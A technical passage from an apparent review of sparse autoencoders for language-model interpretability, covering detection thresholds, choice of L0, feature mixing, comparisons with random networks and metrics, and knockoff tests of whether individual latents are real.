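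Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a harder data set with 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions. On average 20 are active, and their strengths follow a log-normal distribution centred on 1. The average squared strength is 1.13, so the interference has a standard deviation of

√(20 × 1.13/100) = 0.48

The universal threshold for 3,200 atoms is 4.02 × 0.48 = 1.9, almost twice the typical strength. The table compares the two data sets, and its last row is the chance that an active feature's projection exceeds the threshold, allowing for interference and variation in strength.

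| | SynthSAEBench-16k | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Active on average | 34 | 20 |
| Typical strength | 4.5 | 1 |
| Interference | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Universal threshold | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Active features that pass | about 60% | about 5% |

The strength of the features cancels out of this comparison. If k features of equal strength are active in d dimensions, the threshold is below their strength only when

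d > 2k log p

This requires 660 dimensions for SynthSAEBench-16k, which has 768, and 323 for the other data set, which has 100. The formula describes typical combinations of features, and reading back every combination is harder. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map needs a width that grows almost as the square of the number of active features, whereas sparse optimisation can succeed with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

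Even where the threshold is below the features' strength, it is not the best cutoff for F1. Suppose an encoder projects onto all 16,384 true feature directions of SynthSAEBench-16k. With the cutoff at the threshold, 4.2, it makes almost no false detections but misses about 40% of the active features, for an F1 of 0.75. With the cutoff at 3.4, it finds 82% of them and adds about three false detections per sample, for an F1 of 0.87. These F1 scores pool all features, while the benchmark's scores average over latents, so the two are only roughly comparable. Logistic regression probably does better than projection because its weights can be nearly perpendicular to the most common features, which cause a disproportionate share of the interference.

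### SAEs can learn features that are below the threshold

At a threshold of 1.9, the features in Korznikov and colleagues' data should be almost impossible to find. To test this, they trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data exactly. When every feature was active equally often, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. In the BatchTopK SAE, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom.

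The TopK result does not mean that the TopK SAE's latents fire correctly, because an SAE can have nearly perfect atoms while most of its active latents on a given sample are wrong. By the same arithmetic, even if an encoder knew the true directions and kept the 20 largest projections, only about a third of those 20 would belong to active features.

This is possible because an SAE learns each atom from many samples, so interference from other features averages out. A single activation containing a given feature has a cosine of 0.21 with that feature's direction, because the sum of the other active features is almost five times as long as the feature itself. Averaging 100 such activations, after subtracting the overall mean, raises the cosine to 0.91, and averaging 1,000 raises it to 0.99. Collecting 1,000 takes 160,000 samples if the feature fires in one of every 160. If only a third of the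 averaged activations contained the feature and the rest were random, reaching the same cosine would require about nine times as many activations.

The threshold for one token therefore limits how reliably a latent can detect its feature, but not whether training can find the feature's direction. The evidence also accumulates in the tails of the projections. Over a million samples, the projection onto a true direction exceeds 1.9 about 370 times, compared with about 30 for a random direction if interference is Gaussian. (Its tails are slightly heavier here, which narrows the gap but does not close it.)

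Averaging does not explain why only TopK succeeded. An SAE has no labels showing which samples contain a feature. A latent's false firings are also not random, because they occur when the interference points along its atom. Averaging those samples pulls the atom towards its current direction, which may be why the other SAEs got stuck. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every sample leaves training less room to find other ways of representing the data. TopK's success is still somewhat surprising, since the true number of active features typically varies between about 15 and 25, and TopK, unlike BatchTopK, cannot follow this variation.

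They then made some features much more common than others, with firing rates from about one in 16 to three in a million. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. If each SAE had recovered features in order of frequency, the cutoff would have been a firing rate of about one sample in 1,100 for TopK and one in 35 for the others. All the features had the same distribution of strengths, so a per-token threshold would not distinguish common features from rare ones, but whether an SAE found a feature depended on how often it appeared.

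The researchers also trained the same four designs on SynthSAEBench-16k. The last two columns of the table give the average cosine between a true feature and its closest atom.

| Design | Recovered, equal rates | Recovered, varied rates | SynthSAEBench, L0 = 20 | SynthSAEBench, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0.441 | 0.499 |
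| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Every design found better directions at an L0 of 100 than at 20, although the true value is 34. This fits Chanin's finding that a high L0 does them little harm. The ranking of designs is less consistent, with Matryoshka last here but first in the benchmark's own tests. Korznikov and colleagues reused the training settings from their own data set and measured recovery differently, so the details of training may matter as much as the choice of penalty. On language model activations, they found no comparable advantage for TopK.

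These results, like Plascencia's on the diffuse phase, show that good reconstruction is weak evidence of recovery. Setting the right L0 is also not enough, since three of the four designs had exactly the right L0 and still failed to recover the features.

In one of the benchmark's own tests, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the variation in each feature's strength. For every kind of SAE, MCC, which measures how well the directions are learned, rose, while F1, which measures detection, fell. They explain that strong activations make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference. Plain L1 SAEs had the best MCC of all designs when strengths varied most, but the researchers do not know why.

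### Removing interference before applying the threshold

If interference sets the threshold, an encoder that removes some of the interference can use a lower threshold. *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, a post by one of the benchmark's creators, offers some evidence. The author had Anthropic's model Claude search for better SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k and occasionally gave it suggestions. Over about two days, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84.

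One of the changes was an encoder that refines its first estimate of the latents. It reconstructs the activation from them, computes the error and uses it to correct them, which brings the encoder closer to solving the lasso. The author reports that using more than three such steps made the features worse, although it increased the variance explained.

Matching Pursuit SAEs have the same problem. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their MCC and F1 fell. They had learned to use the overlap to improve reconstruction. With a fixed dictionary, solving the lasso exactly removes much of the interference, as the earlier calculation with 50 active features showed. But when the dictionary is learned at the same time, a more powerful encoder has more ways to reconstruct the data with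 the wrong atoms.

A commenter on the post reached an F1 of 0.989 with a simpler method, also found by Claude, which changes only how a trained SAE is used. For each active latent, it does the following:

1. Subtract the contributions of all the *other* active latents from the activation.
2. Project what remains onto the latent's atom.
3. Set the latent to zero if the projection is below a cutoff.

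This is a noise threshold applied after removing most of the interference. A rough calculation shows why it could help. The TopK SAE in the table with an L0 of 20 left about 10% of the variance unexplained. If 10% of the interference's variance also remains, its standard deviation falls from 0.95 to 0.30, and the universal threshold for 4,096 latents falls from 3.9 to 1.2, far below the features' strength of 4 to 5.

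Both searches tried many ideas on one data set, so some of the gains may be specific to it, as the post's author suspects. The commenter had not tried the cutoff on language models. The refining encoder seemed to fail on language models at the step size that worked best on the benchmark. With smaller steps, the author could not distinguish any improvement from noise in the evaluation.

### What happens when L0 is wrong

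In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used smaller data sets to study how a wrong L0 affects the atoms. In the simplest, five perpendicular features are each active on 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 tends to be active with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly.

The researchers then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the atoms for features 1 to 4 each acquired a positive component of feature 0. If feature 0 instead tended to be absent when the others were active, these atoms acquired a negative component of it. When the features were uncorrelated, the atoms did not mix them.

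Two features are enough to see why. Suppose they are perpendicular and have strength 1. Each is active alone on 10% of samples, and both are active on another 10%, which is more often than chance would give. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per sample. If its atoms match the features, it reconstructs single features perfectly and loses one feature whenever both are active. The average squared error is

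0.1 × 1 = 0.1

Now tilt the first atom by an angle θ towards the second feature, and use this latent whenever both features are active. The average error becomes

0.1 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The first term is the error when only the first feature is active, and the second is the error when both are active. For a small angle θ, the first term grows like θ² while the second falls in proportion to θ, so any small tilt lowers the total error. The best angle is about 32°, where the total error is 0.038. If the SAE could use both latents, the correct atoms would give no error, and tilting them could only increase it.

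The paper proves more generally that if an L0 limit sometimes forces a TopK SAE to leave out an active feature, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

The proof assumes only that features are sometimes active together, so it predicts mixing even for uncorrelated features. The experiment found no mixing in that case, probably because a real SAE's decoder has a constant vector, which the proof omits. This vector can supply the average amount of any feature that the latents leave out, so only departures from that average affect the atoms. If feature 0 is less common than usual when feature 1 is active, the constant vector adds too much of feature 0, and feature 1's atom compensates by subtracting some of it, which would also explain the negative components.

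A larger test used 50 perpendicular features with a true L0 of 11. The SAE learned all 50 when trained at an L0 of 11, but at an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of features. This incorrect dictionary still had a lower squared error than the correct one at an L0 of 5 (2.73 versus 4.88), so a researcher who compared them by reconstruction at equal sparsity would reject the correct dictionary.

At an L0 of 18, some latents also mixed features, though for a different reason, and many were still correct. With more active latents than features, the SAE can spread a feature over several latents without losing accuracy, but the correct dictionary is no worse than the alternatives.

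### Finding the right L0 without knowing the features

One can detect mixing without knowing the true features, because two atoms that both contain some of the same extra feature are no longer perpendicular. For example, if a shared feature has a weight of 0.3 in each of two unit-length atoms whose other parts are perpendicular, the cosine between the atoms is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore average the absolute cosine over all pairs of atoms and look for the L0 that minimizes this average.

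In the data set with 50 features, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed close to the true value when the 50 features shared 40 dimensions and therefore overlapped. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The right L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width as well as the data.

For JumpReLU SAEs, L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of λ. This resembles the bend in L0 discussed earlier, which also requires a gap between the weakest features and whatever disturbs the projections. The difference is that these SAEs learned new atoms for each λ. The gap was unusually clear here because the features were perpendicular and there was no noise.

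The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They compared the average cosine with results on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a classifier can recognise a concept from a few latents. In both models, the average cosine rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best near the same point. At layer 12 of Gemma, the average cosine was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Most public SAEs in their survey had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that L0 is usually too low.

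The agreement between the two measures is evidence that a very low L0 is harmful, but it doesn't establish that 200 is the right value. In one Gemma layer, the average cosine was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, and the researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. Sparse probing is also biased: Chanin found that on synthetic data it follows MCC more closely than F1, because the classifier can set its own threshold for each latent and so ignore weak false firings. The best L0 for probing may therefore be too high for someone who wants each latent to fire only when its feature is present.

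The average cosine can detect mixing, but a low value does not show that the atoms are features. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017, so a dictionary of random atoms would also have a low average.

A single L0 may not suit every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected Gemma's activations onto the atoms at an L0 of 750. Most projections were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing, but a new group of very large projections also appeared. They suspect that L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. A trained BatchTopK SAE applies one cutoff to all its latents, whereas a JumpReLU SAE learns one for each. The JumpReLU SAEs did much better at probing when L0 was high, which is another reason to calculate a separate noise level for each atom.

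### A larger penalty also moves the atoms

In a regression with fixed columns, a penalty that is too large drops weak variables and shrinks the coefficients of the others, though refitting can undo the shrinkage. In an SAE, the remaining atoms can also change to compensate for the features the penalty removed, and refitting the coefficients does not reverse that change.

The size of this effect can be estimated for a noise threshold. Suppose a feature of strength 10σ has its own latent, and a perpendicular feature of strength 3σ is too weak to pass a threshold of 4.41σ. The weak feature is present on half of the tokens where the strong one is active, and on 5% of the others. The decoder's constant vector can supply the 5%. When the strong feature is active, this leaves an average of

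(0.5 − 0.05) × 3σ = 1.35σ

of the weak feature for the strong feature's atom to absorb. The atom tilts by about 8°, and its cosine with the true direction is still 0.99. One weak feature does little harm, but the effects add up. With 20 such weak features, all perpendicular, the atom would tilt by about 31° and its cosine would fall to 0.86.

The benchmark shows a similar effect from features that have no latent. *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* trained a decoder with 4,096 atoms using the true activity of the features, so no latent ever fired wrongly. The decoder's MCC was still only about 0.87. Even perfect selection does not give the right atoms when the same 4,096 atoms also have to account for another 12,288 features.

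Starting training with L0 too low is harder to correct than starting with it too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 during training on the data with 50 features. SAEs that went down from an L0 of 20 to 11 learned the correct features. Those that went up from 2 to 11 did not fully recover, because the mixed atoms were a local minimum that training could not easily leave. Gradually lowering the number of active latents was also one of the changes that improved F1 on SynthSAEBench-16k.

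A researcher who wants to use a noise threshold should therefore start with a small penalty and raise it towards the threshold, as Ma and colleagues did for supervised networks. A more cautious option is to train at a high L0, freeze the atoms, and only then use the threshold to decide which latents are active, so that it cannot distort the dictionary.

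## Comparing trained dictionaries with random ones

With synthetic data, a researcher can compare an SAE's atoms with the true features. A language model's true features are unknown, so a researcher can instead make part of the system random and see whether the SAE's scores drop. If the scores don't drop, good scores aren't evidence that training got that part right.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test interpretability findings in this way. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because they had not corrected for testing many regions at once. Neural networks can produce similar results. In the paper's example, a simple classifier used the activations of a language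 model with random weights to predict, with some success, whether film reviews were positive.

The paper argues that researchers should treat explanations of a network as statistical estimates, report how uncertain they are, and check whether different explanations would fit equally well. A simple first step is to repeat each analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights, although the paper calls correcting the false findings this reveals a low bar. It also lists milder alternatives, such as resetting a single block of the network, using a partly trained checkpoint, or applying a random rotation to the activations. The rotation would be useless for testing an SAE, because rotating the encoder weights and atoms in the same way gives exactly the same coefficients and loss.

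The table lists the random systems discussed below. "Frozen" means that training leaves a part at its random starting values.

| Random part | What training still learns | What a tie with an ordinary SAE shows |
|---|---|---|
| The language model's weights | The whole SAE | The score does not depend on what the language model learned |
| The atoms (frozen decoder) | Encoder weights and thresholds | The score does not require learned atoms |
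| Most of each atom (soft-frozen decoder) | Encoder weights, thresholds and a limited change to each atom | The score does not require atoms to move far from where they started |
| The encoder weights (frozen encoder) | Thresholds and atoms | The score does not require learned encoder directions |
| The whole SAE | Nothing, apart from one threshold set to match L0 | The score requires no learning by the SAE |

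### Random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The SAEs had 64 latents per dimension and k = 32. The researchers compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
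- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs

They took 100 random latents from each SAE and had a language model describe what activates each one. The language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in new examples activated the latent. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three random models overlapped across layers, while the control scored close to chance. The random models' reconstruction quality was also generally closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

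The gap between trained and random models was larger for the smallest models. Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model likewise found that interpretability scores separated trained from random models well. One possible reason is that a wide enough SAE can give every token its own latent, and a latent that fires on exactly one token is very easy to describe. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The SAEs for Pythia-70M had only 32,768 latents, while those for Pythia-6.9B had 262,144.

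To see whether the latents differed in other ways, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples, the entropy is

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of log 8 ≈ 2.08. In trained models, entropy increased with depth, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract features. In random models, entropy tended to be lower and did not increase in this way. Entropy therefore separated trained from random models better than the interpretability scores did.

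High entropy alone does not show that a latent is abstract. The control's latents also had high entropy, firing on many different tokens because their inputs were noise. The evidence is stronger if a description can also predict when the latent fires.

Researchers made a similar point in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. According to one reply, the scores are probably similar because SAEs on random networks still have single-token latents, which are the easiest to explain. The reply's example of something an SAE would not find in a random network is a latent that tracks a token's position. Another reply quotes Anthropic's 2023 study, which found many single-token latents in a random model. Other latents in that model fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the Anthropic team could not find sensible interpretations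 for them.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares SAE dictionaries trained on Pythia-70M with dictionaries trained on a version that has random weights but the original embeddings. The SAEs explained 75% of the variance on average for the trained model and 71% for the random one, so reconstruction barely distinguished the two models. The researchers then paired latents that fired on the same tokens and measured how well a linear map could align the paired atoms. The similarity was very low, even between the same layers of the two models.

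They take this as evidence that the similarities between different trained models come from what the models compute, and not just from the text. But the alignment score measures how the atoms are arranged, and two SAEs could both have latents for "dog" and "cat" while their networks place those directions differently. Only 1% of latent pairs passed the researchers' filters, which suggests that the latents also fired differently. However, only 2% to 4% passed in most of their comparisons between SAEs trained on the same small amount of data, so the difference is modest.

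### Random atoms and random encoders

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic experiment is described above, also made parts of the SAE random. They used activations from two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, with 32 latents per activation dimension (73,728 in total for Gemma).

Their abstract compares random baselines with ordinary SAEs on three measures, but the numbers come from different baselines:

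- **Interpretability, 0.87 against 0.90.** This is the soft-frozen decoder, for which the main text gives 0.88. The score is the accuracy with which a language model predicts, from a description, whether a latent fires on a text.
- **Sparse probing, 0.69 against 0.72.** This is the frozen decoder. The score is how accurately a classifier recognises a concept from the single most useful latent.
- **Causal editing, 0.73 against 0.72.** This is the soft-frozen decoder again. The test changes latents to alter one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving other facts about Paris alone.

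The next table shows all three baselines for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

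No baseline matches the ordinary SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder matches it on editing but is 13 points worse at probing with five latents. The frozen decoder comes close on single-latent probing but is 17 points worse at editing. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents have interpretability scores above 0.7.

The frozen decoder in the table also had some help, because its atoms came from a Gaussian with the activations' covariance. With atoms in uniformly random directions, it explained only 43% of the variance. This is about as well as random atoms would do on white noise. The 160 largest of 73,728 Gaussian projections have an average square of about 10, so each selected atom has a squared cosine of about 10/2304 = 0.0043 with the noise vector. Together they explain roughly

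160 × 0.0043 / (1 + 160 × 0.0043) = 41%

of its squared length. The denominator is there because atoms that all point slightly towards the same vector overlap.

The soft-frozen decoder is harder to interpret. Its atoms can move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying that close to any atom's starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the baseline does well without learning the features' directions.

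However, that calculation is about matching a feature closely. An atom can combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of any perpendicular direction, so its cosine with a feature can reach 0.6. The best match among 73,728 random atoms would typically have a cosine of only 0.1. A soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal about the features, and its encoder can learn without constraint. Raising the minimum cosine with the starting direction to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, lowered variance explained to 69% and the editing score to 0.681.

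They chose this baseline because SAEs seem to make most of their progress before the atoms have moved far. One JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of training, when most of its atoms were still close to where they had started, and 86% at the end. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well without atoms that closely match features, though the later movement may still matter.

Some of the apparent ties are also uninformative. Across both models and all baselines, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so the remaining comparisons may have had too few runs to detect a difference.

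At Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, every editing score was between 0.48 and 0.54. One of the frozen-decoder SAEs for Llama explained none of the variance and scored at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary SAE. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. Similar scores near 0.5 are therefore not evidence that random atoms support editing.

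### Which scores depend on which part

Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, and included two controls that help explain these results. One shuffles the atoms of a trained Gemma Scope SAE, so each latent keeps its encoder weights but gets another latent's atom. The other replaces the whole SAE with random weights and sets a single threshold to match the original L0 of about 125.

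| SAE | Interpretability | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled atoms | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| Entirely random | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the atoms has no effect on interpretability or probing, because both depend only on when latents fire. An SAE could have useless atoms and still score perfectly on both. A frozen decoder's good probing score is therefore weak evidence about whether ordinary SAEs have meaningful atoms, though it shows that an encoder can learn useful latents when the atoms are random.

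The two papers' probing results agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. A random encoder reduced five-latent accuracy from 0.849 to 0.731 in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment and from 0.858 to 0.744 in Chanin's. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how high the random score is. Chanin emphasises that it is clearly below the original, but warns that a casual reader could take it for the score of a weak but meaningful SAE. Both are right. The random score is high because, with tens of thousands of random latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept.

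The scores are also noisy. Chanin repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be to indicate a real difference. The minimum gap was 0.035 for single-latent probing on the usual five data sets, but only 0.004 for a version with 113. For interpretability, it was 0.016 when averaging over 1,000 latents. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over 200, which makes the sampling noise more than twice as large, so the gap between their scores of 0.88 and 0.90 could be chance.

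Two other tests in SAEBench measure whether removing a few latents removes one concept from a classifier without damaging others. Both scores fell almost to zero for the shuffled and random SAEs, so the tests seem to pass the sanity check. But when many latents were removed, both scores got worse as SAEs trained for longer. On synthetic data, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on one of the tests. A metric can therefore separate trained SAEs from random ones but still rank trained SAEs poorly.

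Small differences between SAEs are even harder to measure. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each and calculated 34 metrics. Only seven reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. A researcher who used the other metrics to choose between similar values of λ would probably be choosing at random.

### Weak metrics, spurious features or sparse text

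There are three common explanations for the ties. The first is that the metrics are weak, which Chanin's controls support directly. An interpretability score that stays at 0.790 after all the atoms are shuffled cannot show that the atoms are meaningful. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues favour this explanation, and say their results do not show that SAEs themselves are flawed.

The second explanation is that SAE features are spurious. The ties are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a weak metric would produce a tie whether or not the features are real. Differences do appear on the stronger metrics. Ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance than the frozen baselines in all 30 comparisons, and latents from trained language models became less specific to single tokens in later layers. Training must therefore add something, although these averages don't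 show which latents it improves.

The third explanation is that text is already sparse. Only one token occurs at each position, and most words and topics are absent from any given passage. Heap and colleagues show why a random network need not destroy this structure. If x = Dz, where z is sparse, then multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The coefficients z are exactly as sparse as before, and only the directions have changed. An SAE can therefore find sparse features in Wx even though W is untrained.

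The random models support this explanation. Latents were interpretable in the version with random embeddings, which gives each token a meaningless but fixed vector, but not in the control, which gives a token a new vector each time it appears. A fixed vector for each token thus seems to be enough to produce interpretable latents.

Random networks may also add sparsity. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues passed sparse data and Gaussian noise through a small random network. SAEs could encode the sparse data with far fewer active latents than the noise, but the difference was small for the network's outputs. The researchers do not know how much each effect contributes in a full language model.

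Whether a single-token latent in a random network is spurious depends on the definition of "real". The latent is real under the generative standard because the token's direction helped produce the activation, but not under the computational standard, since an untrained network hasn't learned to use any features. Comparison with a random transformer can therefore show whether a latent reflects training, but not whether an activation contains anything besides noise.

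### Taking a cutoff from a random system

To set λ, one would simulate the largest projection onto any atom, as in QUT. Projecting real activations onto random atoms would only reproduce the universal threshold with the whole activation counted as noise, because the projections are approximately Gaussian. For Anthropic's scale, that threshold is the λ of 9.7 calculated earlier.

Setting the cutoff using activations from a random transformer and an SAE trained on them would be worse. The SAE's atoms would include directions for single tokens, and the largest projection would usually be onto the direction for the token present. The cutoff would then be about as high as the strength of a token feature, and would remove any weaker feature, even a real one.

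A random system is more useful for deciding which latents to trust after training. No λ comes out of this, but the logic is the same as for QUT:

1. Choose a score that applies to one latent, such as how well a description predicts its activity.
2. Choose a random system and prepare an SAE for it with the same width and L0.
3. Score a large random sample of its latents.
4. Take the 95th percentile as the cutoff.
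5. Keep the latents of the ordinary SAE that score above it.

The results above allow a rough estimate of this method's power, which is the share of real latents it would keep. In Chanin's tests, the average interpretability of 1,000 latents varied by about 0.003 between repeats for this SAE, so single latents should vary by about 0.003 × √1000, or 0.1. The entirely random SAE had an average of 0.694. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, its 95th percentile is

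0.694 + 1.645 × 0.1 = 0.86

The original SAE had an average of 0.790, so only about 25% of its latents would pass. Since 5% of random latents also pass, up to a fifth of the selected latents could be no better than random.

Baselines that are harder to beat leave the test with even less power. The soft-frozen decoder had an average interpretability of 0.88, and no score can exceed 1, so the top 5% of its latents must be nearly perfect and hardly any latent could beat them. If scores from a random transformer have the same distribution as those from a trained one, about 5% of the trained model's latents will pass, the same share as if they were all random. The cutoff would still control errors, but it would select latents no better than chance.

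A 95th percentile threshold also allows many errors in a large SAE. If all 16,384 latents were random, about 820 would pass. QUT controls the chance that *any* pass, so it uses the highest score in each random SAE instead of a percentile over latents. Setting that chance at 5% takes at least 19 independent random SAEs, because a twentieth would exceed the highest score of all the others 5% of the time. Training 19 SAEs like those of Korznikov and colleagues, which took about 12 hours each on one GPU, would take about 228 hours. Entirely random SAEs need no training, so most of the time needed to simulate them would go to scoring their latents.

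Combining two scores could give a test more power than estimating one cutoff more accurately. The test could require a latent to have higher entropy than 95% of latents from a random transformer, and a higher interpretability score than 95% of latents from the control with fresh random embeddings. Most latents from random transformers would fail the first condition, and most from the control would fail the second. Heap and colleagues describe their entropy analysis as preliminary, so it is unclear how many trained latents would pass both. The entropy condition would also reject every latent that detects a single token, including those that the trained model uses.

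## Testing whether a single latent is real

A cutoff from random SAEs compares every latent with the same distribution of scores. Knockoffs, a method from statistics, instead compare each latent with its own synthetic copy. Unlike QUT, they can limit the share of false discoveries even when some latents are real.

### How knockoffs work

*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) addresses the question of which of p variables help predict an outcome. For an SAE, the variables could be the latents, and the outcome could be whether a film review is positive. A variable is null if it adds no information about the outcome once you know all the other variables. A latent that is not null is "real" in an empirical sense, but only with respect to that outcome.

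A researcher generates the knockoffs without looking at the outcome. Swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all 2p variables (the p originals and their p knockoffs) unchanged. For Gaussian variables, matching the means and covariances is enough. The knockoff of variable j has the same variance as variable j and the same covariance with every other variable. Its covariance with variable j is lower than that variance, which makes the two distinguishable.

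The test then has four steps:

1. Fit a lasso that predicts the outcome from the p variables and their p knockoffs.
2. For each variable, calculate W_j = |b_j| − |b̃_j|, where b_j is its coefficient and b̃_j is its knockoff's coefficient.
3. Choose a target false discovery rate q, and find the smallest cutoff t for which (1 + number of W_j at or below −t) / (number of W_j at or above t) is at most q.
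4. Select every variable with W_j at or above t.

If a variable is null, swapping it with its knockoff changes only the sign of W_j, so W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. About as many null variables therefore have W_j above t as below −t. If 100 variables are above t and 9 are below −t, roughly 9 of the 100 are probably false. Real variables mostly have positive W_j, and any with negative W_j can only raise this estimate. The false discovery rate stays at or below q however many variables are real.

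The lasso in the first step still needs a λ, which can be chosen by any method that treats the variables and their knockoffs alike, such as cross-validation. A poor λ makes the test miss more real variables, but the false discovery rate stays at or below q. This guarantee requires independent observations and a known distribution for the variables.

### A knockoff test of SAE latents

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 examples from a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The study kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation, because estimating their covariance reliably takes more examples than latents. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of the 512 (25%), at a cutoff of 0.158. By the formula above, at most 11 latents had W_j at or below −0.158.

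The study concludes that about 25% of highly active latents carry information about the task, and that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations". The second claim does not follow, because a latent with a real but weak effect can also miss the cutoff. We can roughly estimate how often this happened from the signs of W_j. W_j was positive for 332 of the 512 latents, so it was negative for at most 180. If null latents are equally likely to have either sign, at most about 360 latents are null, and at least 150 carry some information about sentiment. About 117 of those would be among the 129 selected, so the test probably missed 30 or more.

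A latent unrelated to sentiment can fail this test without being noise. For example, a latent that detects legal citations should fail, however well it detects them.

Redundant latents can also fail the test. Candès and colleagues give an example in which the outcome depends on X₁ + X₂ and a third variable equals X₁ − X₂. Any two of the three variables determine the third, so all three are null, even though together they predict the outcome. Similarly, two latents that always fire together at proportional strengths are both null, because neither adds information once the other is known.

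The test accounts for the other 511 latents in the study but not for the 32,256 excluded ones, so a latent may pass only because it is correlated with an excluded latent that tracks sentiment.

The most serious problem is that the study drew its knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution with the latents' covariance. It acknowledges this "Gaussian surrogate" in its abstract, but says in its list of contributions that the method does not assume normality. SAE latents are far from Gaussian. One of the ten latents with the highest W_j was active on only 5% of the examples and exactly zero on the rest. A Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero, so swapping the two would visibly change the data.

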